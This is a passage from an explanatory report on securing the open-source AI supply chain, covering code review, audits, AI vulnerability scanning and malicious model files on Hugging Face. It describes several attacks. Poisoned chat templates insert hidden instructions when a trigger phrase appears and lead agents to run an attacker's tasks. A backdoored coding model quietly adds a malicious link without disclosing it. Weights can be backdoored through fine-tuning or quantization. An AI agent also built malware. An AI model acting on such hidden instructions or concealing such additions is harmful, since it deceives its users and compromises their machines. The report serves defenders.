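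Changes that AI agents submit under their own names get even less attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied about 33,600 of them in popular repositories of all kinds. It found no recorded review for 61%, and by its counts only about 16% had a recorded review involving a human. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that humans reviewed is presumably higher.

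Projects may be starting to review more of the changes that agents submit. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of repositories that accepted changes from agents merged all of them without review in May 2025, and 13% did by February 2026. Maintainers also appear to choose what to check by how risky it looks. They skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes but for 69% of agents' changes to tests. This is a sensible way to use limited time to catch honest mistakes, but it is less safe against a deliberate attacker, as the xz case showed.

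Outside funding has improved security at some projects. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a fund that has given money and security training to 138 open-source projects, including some that AI developers depend on heavily. The work has led to 191 new CVEs, which is good news if a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that code is safe. Maintainers of SciPy, a scientific computing library, say they went from no security scans to scanning every change. These figures come from the sponsor and mostly count activity, so they do not show how many flaws remain.

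OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, came into wide use before many people had reviewed its code. The security company AISLE wrote that millions of people were running it while "very few have actually been auditing it", and that AISLE's own AI system had found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities disclosed by then. AISLE had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenClaw's founder has since said that the project brought in more maintainers and several scanning tools to check changes, and Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of OpenClaw for OpenAI.

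### What happened when somebody audited safetensors

Safetensors is a library and file format for storing model weights. Each file has a header, which lists the arrays of numbers and where each begins and ends, followed by the numbers themselves. Hugging Face created it because loading a model in the older pickle format could run an attacker's code. Since the format was meant to be safe, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged an outside audit before making it their default.

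Two consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the Safetensors library in one week of March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) identifies the exact snapshot of the code they examined. They asked whether a malicious file could run code or crash the program, whether the library checked its input properly, and whether the format was defined well enough that different programs would read a file the same way. They read the code, ran static analysis tools, and wrote tests that saved and reloaded randomly generated data to see whether it came back unchanged.

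They reported ten findings, none rated high severity. Three were medium, three were low, three were informational, and they could not determine the severity of the last one.

The most interesting flaw was that the library did not compare the positions in the header with the actual length of the file, so an attacker could add anything at the end and the file would still count as valid. The attacker could use this to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program could load a harmless model from it while another loaded a backdoored one. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their PDF report a valid ZIP archive as well, with four example polyglots inside.

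The auditors also found a problem with the header, which uses JSON, a common text format for structured data. The JSON standard does not define how to handle a name that appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but other programs would silently keep the first or the last entry, so two programs could again load different models from one file. The auditors also found that the existing tests ran over 87% of the lines of code but rarely included malicious input.

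Hugging Face then made changes, and the auditors checked them in April. They marked nine of the ten findings as resolved. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end, and it checks its arithmetic when it calculates sizes. The developers had also fixed the tenth finding, which concerned empty arrays, but had to reverse the fix because PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, produces files that contain empty arrays.

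At least one issue marked "resolved" still left users at risk. The repository included a script for converting older PyTorch files to safetensors, and it loaded the old file unsafely, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. The developers added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors accepted this as a resolution, but a user who clicks through the prompt is still exposed.

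The sponsors' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code. This was a fair description of the library, but the announcement's list of important findings left out the conversion script. The sponsors acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Dahlgren and colleagues were more cautious in their audit, warning readers not to treat their findings as a complete list.

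The auditors had also advised Hugging Face to drop JSON in the next version of the format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* still describes a JSON header in the format, which is now the default for distributing models on the hub. Auditors can only recommend changes, and Hugging Face may have good reasons to keep JSON, since changing such a widely used format would break a great deal of software.

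### What an audit covers, and what it costs

An audit of this kind shows what problems particular people found in one version of a component, given the time they had and the questions they asked. It does not certify that the component is secure. The safetensors audit is quite informative because the library is small and its job is simple. If the same two people had spent the same week on a program the size of vLLM, the audit would be much less informative.

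The claim also becomes less useful as the code changes. The audit covered a snapshot of safetensors from March 2023, and a company that installs the library today gets a different version. Even if nobody had touched the library, a change in a dependency could alter its behaviour, and the auditors gave the package that reads its JSON as an example. The audit does not cover the models that people store in the format.

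Who paid for the audit also matters. The organisations behind safetensors chose and hired their own auditor, as is normal in the industry, and an auditor who wants more work has some reason to be gentle. Publishing the full report was a good response because it let outsiders see the unflattering parts. The auditors of the 25 projects were more independent because they did not work for the maintainers, but they had far less time for each project.

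Anyone who depends on software described as "independently audited" should read the audit report to check which version was audited, what the audit covered, how many person-weeks it took and whether the auditors checked the fixes. If there is no public report, users have little reason to rely on the claim.

Security firms rarely publish what they charge for a review, but some publish how much time it took. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* lists two public assessments of AI software, which took two person-weeks for safetensors and four for YOLOv7, an image-recognition model. The list is incomplete, since Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2025) describes another, of Hugging Face's Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models. For comparison, GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* says its fund pays $10,000 per project, which supports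 three weeks of training and two later check-ins but does not pay for an audit.

These amounts are modest for one component but enormous once its dependencies are included. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages in their reference stack for an AI operation. At two person-weeks each, one auditor would need more than 440 years to review them all once. OSTIF's *Hack to the Future* page reports that the fund published 24 audits in 2025, with 231 findings that affected security. At that rate, auditing the same packages would take about 480 years. Nobody needs to audit all of them, and it would make sense to start with the ones that handle untrusted input or secrets. But even on a much shorter list, many packages would change before the auditors finished.

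The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, and a co-founder of Alpha-Omega spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among even 200,000 projects, the grants would come to about $62 each. Covering that many would require much cheaper reviews, which AI tools may provide. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that such tools compress weeks or months of manual bug-hunting into hours.

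## Can AI models supply the missing code review?

If AI tools can find bugs in hours rather than weeks, the shortage of human reviewers matters less. Several organisations have run such tools on open-source software and published what they found. Anyone relying on a scan also needs to know what the tools missed, which is harder to learn.

### How an AI review runs

The best-documented systems come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of all seven finalists. The systems differ a good deal, but most follow similar steps.

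The model first reads the repository using code-search and analysis tools and proposes possible flaws, such as a function that copies a user's input into memory without checking its length. The system then tries to trigger the flaw by writing an input that should make the program misbehave and running the program with a sanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory. A fuzzer often varies the model's failed inputs, since some may be nearly right.

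A candidate flaw that the system cannot trigger may be a false alarm or a real flaw that is hard to reach. Having more models assess it is a poor substitute for a test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but one practical test showed that it did not.

After the system triggers a flaw, it works out the cause and drafts a fix. It then rebuilds the program, checks that the same input no longer triggers the flaw, and usually runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, it tries again.

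A computer can check whether a patch builds, passes tests and avoids a crash, but it can't easily check that the fix is right. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite having passed every automated check. *PatchBench* (2026) added stricter checks, including whether the program still gave the expected output on harmless inputs, and the average pass rate was 63.4%.

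A test also cannot show whether a crash is a security flaw. The project behind Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when the library processes a file. The project therefore doesn't count an exception caused by a document as a vulnerability, as OSTIF found when it followed up on the competition's results.

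### The AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

In the August 2025 final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

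Some of the flaws could be found without new AI. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and under ideal conditions it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of 40 in the C programs but only 4 of 23 in the Java programs, where the language models were more useful. The scored programs also came with harnesses, small pieces of code that feed test inputs to a program. If a project had none, somebody would have to write them first.

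The real findings still needed a lot of human work. Engineers working with OSTIF reproduced 27 candidate issues, but the projects did not consider some of them security issues, and maintainers had already fixed others.

Google's agent Big Sleep has a shorter public record. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the first 20 published flaws found by Big Sleep, which the agent also reproduced before a human verified them. A month earlier, Google had announced that Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers already knew about. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies it as CVE-2025-6965. Big Sleep found this flaw with the help of intelligence from Google's threat analysts.

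A list of successes leaves out false alarms and missed vulnerabilities, but finding new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL is impressive because many people have reviewed its code since Heartbleed. In January 2026 its maintainers announced twelve new vulnerabilities, and AISLE's AI system had found all twelve, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

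### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. It called this Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results in May. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

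The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these counts for 2 November, covering all its Claude models and all levels of severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without the firms' check | 3,225 |
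| Findings with a known patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about one in six. The programme prioritises serious findings, so the rate may differ for the rest. It also counts a bug as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The firms had not checked most of the reports that maintainers received, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

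About one in eight reported findings has a known patch. Some maintainers are still within the usual 90 days allowed to fix a flaw before its details become public, and many have more reports than they can handle.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding's details in advance and the details later, so anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed them in between. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the hash also covers the exact version of the code in which the model found the flaw. A matching hash doesn't show that the finding is correct.

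In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings in the published records. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also could not reconcile the 421 patched findings then shown on the dashboard with the 202 in the detailed ledger.

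The programme has published little about AI components so far. The CVE records on its dashboard are for general software such as Linux, Wireshark and LibreOffice, and none is for an AI library. AI systems do run on much of that software, and the many findings not yet made public may include some in AI projects.

### Did the new model make the difference?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

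The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. In May, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported five flaws, only one of which proved to be a vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter. Garrity's figures suggest that its severity ratings still differed considerably from the maintainers'.

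### How much do the scans miss?

Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so researchers use known flaws to measure how many a reviewer misses. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real cases from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the cases were code changes that had introduced a flaw. The models received each change and the surrounding repository, with no hint about the flaw. The weakest model found 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest found 78.1%.

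All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, far more than would be expected if their misses were independent. The best four each missed about a quarter of the flaws, so in that case all four would miss only about one flaw in 265. Different models evidently tend to miss the same flaws, as human readers do, so running several adds less assurance than the same number of independent scans would.

In 68% of misses, the model reported something in a file that held the flaw but gave the wrong explanation, so a maintainer who followed the report might fix the wrong thing. Users also can't judge a scan by the model's name alone, because the software around the model affects the results. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered the share of flaws found by 8.3 percentage points, while Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised it by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed.

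Private code gives similar results. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on past vulnerabilities at their employer, Airbnb. At best, a model found 57% of 40 flaws when shown the change that introduced them, and 69% of 49 when it searched the whole repository. The first test excluded flaws that took several changes to create, such as when one change adds dangerous code that is switched off and a later change switches it on. A patient saboteur like the one behind xz could work this way.

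*AgentLens* (2026) presents a tool for auditing AI agents. In a test on five agents, the tool found 15 of 20 known flaws and raised no false alarms. Some of the flaws it looks for are prompt injections hidden in a project's documentation. The test was small, and the tool's developers ran it themselves, but the result suggests that automated review can extend to flaws of this kind.

### HAWK and the review of a public standard

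AI can also review the design of a standard before anyone writes a program that follows it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, entered it in a NIST competition for new standards, where it passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

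HAWK depends on a difficult problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one, and the resulting attack effectively halves HAWK's key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but doubling the keys to restore the original security would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the trade site PostQuantum.com.

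Openness helped because anyone could study the published design without permission. But experts had been able to study the design for two years, and none had found the attack. HAWK was also an unusually good case for a model because people can run the attack on a computer and see that it works. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that another result from the same work, on a weakened form of the encryption standard AES, was correct.

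The AES work also shows that a model's failure to find an attack can be weak evidence that none exists. In its first runs, the model found nothing and reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it eventually produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one.

### When does a scan count as a review?

"An AI scanned it" could mean months of work with outside firms checking the findings, or a maintainer pasting one file into a chatbot. Neither is necessarily an independent review. A firm that reproduces a model's finding has independently checked that finding, but may not have looked at the rest of the code.

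Whether an AI scan counts as independent review depends largely on who runs it. The Glasswing partners scanned their own software, which is useful but is still self-checking. Anthropic's scans of other people's projects were more independent. An AI company that uses its own model to check its own agent is less independent, and a model that reviews code it wrote may repeat its original mistake.

Like an audit, an AI scan covers only one version. But a project can repeat the scan for every release, or for every change, at far lower cost than rehiring two consultants.

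Anthropic's ledger of published findings lists only flaws, so users can't use it to tell a project that was scanned and found clean from one that nobody scanned. To rely on a clean result, a user would need the same details as for a human audit, plus which model was used and how it was set up.

Even a good scan of source code cannot show how a particular company has configured its server or what a model's weights will do. It may also miss problems that can't be traced to a line of code, like the planted health document in the 25-project audit. A method that confirms flaws by making programs crash will be less useful for a faulty permission check, which lets the wrong person in without causing an error.

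People and models working together may come closer to supplying the missing code review. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers working with maintainers and an OpenAI model submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects.

### Attackers and access to the tools

Attackers can scan the same public code. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find it, fix it and get users to install the fix. In November, more than 4,000 of Anthropic's reported findings had no known patch, and an attacker with a comparable model could presumably find some of them. Keeping source code secret would give only partial protection, since automated systems were already attacking compiled programs in a DARPA contest a decade ago. Defenders do have one clear advantage because they can scan a change before anyone else receives it.

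Restricting the strongest tools gives selected defenders a head start. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but most open-source projects are still left out. In July 2026, OpenAI published the code of its Codex Security client, the program that developers run. But *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only approved customers could use the scanner behind it. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the part that looks for flaws.

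The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition hosted by the Linux Foundation, wants defensive models and tools to be open. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders should be able to inspect such tools, adapt them and run them on their own machines, and that their defences should keep working when they change vendors. Running the tools locally would suit a company that cannot send its code to an outside service. The alliance also proposes a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near misses. Its case includes no measurements of how well the open tools perform, and attackers could use the same tools.

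Results so far are mixed. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested openly available models on Python projects and found that they raised many false alarms and had very low accuracy. The researchers used an ordinary scanner, Bandit, as their baseline, so they could not confirm some apparent flaws that Bandit had missed. In the larger test by Yang and colleagues, GLM 5.3 was statistically tied with the best models. It belongs to the same family as the open-weight GLM-5.2.

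Open tools can also depend on closed models. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open source, but the teams had used credits from commercial AI companies to run them. A volunteer project that adopts one of these systems also needs money for a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers with this work.

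## Can loading a model file compromise a computer?

The company with the in-house chatbot also has to download a model, and a review of vLLM's source code does not cover that file. Some model formats can hold instructions that the computer runs while opening the file, though people tend to think of a model as data, like a photograph. Many repositories on a hub also include programs alongside the weights. Loading a stranger's model can therefore give the stranger control of the computer. The risk depends mostly on the format and on a few settings in the program that loads the model.

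### Pickle files

Python, the language of most AI software, has a standard format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file holds a series of steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call a named function. Legitimate files need this, for example to rebuild an array of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. The program that opens the file then runs those commands with the user's permissions, before the model produces any output. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* singles out pickle as a format that allows such attacks.

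*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a case from May in which two files named like ordinary weights ran shell commands when loaded, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, Hugging Face usually flags such models without removing them. It did remove a fake copy of the model Qwen2, which *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* dates to March 2026. A researcher had reported the copy three days after it was uploaded.

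PyTorch, which reads many of these files, has been safer since version 2.6. By default, it now allows only the operations needed to rebuild a model's weights and rejects files that contain any others. Users can turn this protection off, and older versions do not have it on by default.

### Scripts that come with the model

Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for many standard model designs. A developer with a new design can put the missing Python code in the model's repository and give its location in a configuration file. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. That user is then running a stranger's program. A safe weight format gives no protection against it, because the program can run before the library reads any weights.

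The security firm JFrog found an attack of this kind in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model with malicious code in a loading script, two pickle files and a chat template. The default settings of Transformers and of recent PyTorch versions block all three routes, so the attack could work only against users who had changed a setting or ran other software. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, where the malicious code stole the agent's passwords and published them.

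Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Popular models can be fake

An attacker can also ask the user to run a program. In May 2026 somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an openly released model, into a new repository under the name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the copy was nearly word for word but told users to run an included script. In the script, a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity instead fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

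The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown.

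Download counts are a poor guide to how well people have examined a component, and they are easy to fake, as are trending lists. Following a link from OpenAI's own website would have been more useful.

### Chat templates that rewrite the conversation

Chat templates give attackers another way to compromise a computer, because the inference engine runs them on every message. Many engines run templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates them from the rest of the computer. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running local models, ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run code on the machine. Even a sandboxed template can change the text the model receives, because templates format that text.

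An attacker can take a harmless model, add a few lines to its template and upload the result. The new lines might check the user's message for a certain phrase and, if they find it, insert an instruction that never appears in the chat window. The model treats this instruction as if it came from the operator. A filter that checks only the user's message cannot catch the instruction, because the template adds it afterwards.

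*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four inference engines. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, with no measured decline otherwise. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking, poisoned templates made agents carry out the attacker's task in 19% to 69% of runs, depending on the model.

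The researchers also poisoned a model for the coding agent OpenHands. The model wrote clean code for a web application until the user asked it to "make it production ready". It then did the requested work but also added a link to a script on the researchers' server, without mentioning the link in its explanation.

These attacks are hard for users to notice. Many people run models from GGUF files, which package the weights, settings and chat template together. The original developer often publishes only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions. A repository may hold several of these, but *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) found that Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the file that most people download.

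Hugging Face replied that this was an issue with how its page displays templates, not a vulnerability. The company behind LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the original developer's version and spot an added block. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own standing instructions, so a difference is often harmless. Still, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which seems few enough for a hub to have someone look at each one.

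### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors solves the pickle problem because its files contain no instructions for the computer to run. After the 2023 audit, the library also began rejecting files with extra data at the end, which makes it harder to hide a program there.

The format protects only the weight file. A repository that uses it can still include a loading script, and its chat template, stored in a separate file, works the same way as in GGUF. A safe format also does not rule out a backdoor in the weights.

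The auditors criticised the script for converting old files to safetensors, but Hugging Face's automated conversion account also posed a risk. The account converted people's models and proposed the new files to their owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, HiddenLayer showed that a malicious PyTorch model could let an attacker impersonate this account and replace the models of anyone who accepted its proposals.

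### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

Template attacks had been demonstrated only in the laboratory until November 2026, when the Malspark project reported finding them in use. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

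An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models. Each contained a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads. The program could steal browser passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. The chat template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would extract and start the hidden program.

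Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and added the malicious instruction only on the 26th, so anyone who checked the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. A user who kept the first version would not have received the trigger, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has said publicly what it would have done.

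Loading any of these five models was not enough to infect a computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that the user also had to run the suggested command or have given an agent permission to run commands. Both are common, but a download did not necessarily lead to an infection, so the word "victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is misleading. Hugging Face also counts downloads, not people, and some of the 1,946 downloads of Mir2k's models came before the trigger existed.

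Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories. By then they had been downloaded a total of 2,807 times, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, and confirmed from its hash that it was the same file.

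### Why another scanner flagged 51,700 models

Five bad models among more than three million repositories is about one in 650,000. Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub for Hugging Face, has flagged a much larger share. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or roughly one in 27 of the 1.41 million repositories the company had scanned by 1 April 2025.

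The two scans counted different things. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. Its total can include an old pickle file from an honest university group, and several issues from a single model. Düzgün counted models deliberately built to cause harm. His scan focused on poisoned templates and hidden bytes, so it could have missed a malicious pickle file.

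In an earlier study, JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by HITB (2024). JFrog considered only 10 of them "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with anything that could run code or otherwise looked unsafe | 51,700 |
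| HITB, March 2024 | Models that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded | About 100, of which 10 truly malicious |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | GGUF models with a deliberately planted attack | 5 |

Press reports often overlook this distinction. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) cites the 352,000 issues to support its headline, but the figure does not justify it. The broader count is still useful to a cautious company, which may reasonably refuse any file that can run code, whoever made it.

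### Most alarms would be false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner would mostly raise false alarms. Of the repositories in Malspark's scan, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand. It would raise about 226 false alarms. Even if it caught all five malicious repositories, the share of its alarms that were correct would be

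5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2%

About 98% of its warnings would be wrong, although the scanner judged 99.9% of the harmless repositories correctly.

A hub can manage this problem, since one person spending ten minutes on each alarm could check all 231 in about a week. It is worse for a user who sees a warning and cannot check it. If nearly every warning is false, users learn to click through them.

Reducing false alarms therefore matters a great deal. The Next Web reports that JFrog's scanner, which Hugging Face added, eliminated 96% of false positives in detecting malicious models. If the imaginary scanner's false alarms fell by the same share, it would raise about nine, and roughly a third of its warnings would be correct.

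A clean scan also gives less reassurance than it seems to. A GGUF repository chosen at random had about a 1 in 45,000 chance of being one of the five malicious ones, so most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of attacks, not from the scan. The risk was much higher for anyone looking for a model without the usual restrictions, because all five were advertised that way.

Attackers have also evaded the scanners. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that the hub's checks missed, apparently because one scanner did not recognise the file as a pickle. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that poisoned test models passed every scan on the hub, since no scanner was designed to assess the instructions in a template. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many language models.

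### Who uses the flagged models?

A dangerous file can do harm only if someone loads it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for flagged models in other people's software. They searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models from Insights DB, Protect AI's public database of scan results, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The names appeared in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

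Here too, a flagged model may not be malicious. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that Insights DB labels models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, and that people can dispute a label. The flagged model with the most references (976) was one Hugging Face had made for testing software.

The next most common was a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which Nguyen and colleagues found in 449 repositories. The database had flagged it because its pickle file could run code. People had trained another 24 models from it, and 20 of those still used the old file format.

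The researchers then examined how developers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They used a program to extract the most common coding patterns. In the simplest, the developer passes the model's name directly to a loading function. In others, the name first goes through a variable or another function, or the code loads the model only under certain conditions, such as when no copy is already on the machine. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its hash matched the expected value.

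That is strong evidence that such checks are uncommon, but not that nobody makes them. The method finds common patterns, so it could miss a rare check. A company might also check models once, when it copies them to an internal server, and the code that later loads them would contain no trace of that check.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or disabled an available protection against unsafe pickle files. That count probably overstates the current danger, because it includes code that did not mention PyTorch's protection, which recent versions apply by default. In 48 places, developers had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true, which is harder to excuse.

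Nguyen and colleagues did not run any of the software, so their study cannot show that any of these projects was attacked. Many AI libraries download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, and the researchers propose that those functions alert developers who request a flagged model. Developers would then see the warning without visiting the model's page, but they would keep reading such alerts only if the alerts were right far more than 2% of the time.

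## Can anyone tell from published weights whether a model has a hidden behaviour?

Safe file formats and loading settings protect the computer that opens a model, but they don't show how the model will behave. A model could load safely and answer normally for months, then write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Checking its chat template and loading script wouldn't reveal this, because the behaviour would come from the weights.

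An attacker can plant such a backdoor in several ways. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to its training examples, so if some examples pair a trigger phrase with a harmful answer, the model learns that pairing too. An attacker might slip such examples into the text that a developer collects from the web, or download a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and upload the result as an improved version. An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model did this to small models in 16.5 minutes for $1.74.

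People who convert models into smaller formats can also insert backdoors. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that researchers have done this during the conversion itself, for example by controlling which way a compromised tool rounds the weights.

Reading the weights does not reveal the trigger, because the file doesn't store it as text. Planting a trigger through training changes many numbers slightly, as does legitimate fine-tuning.

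### How many poisoned documents does it take?

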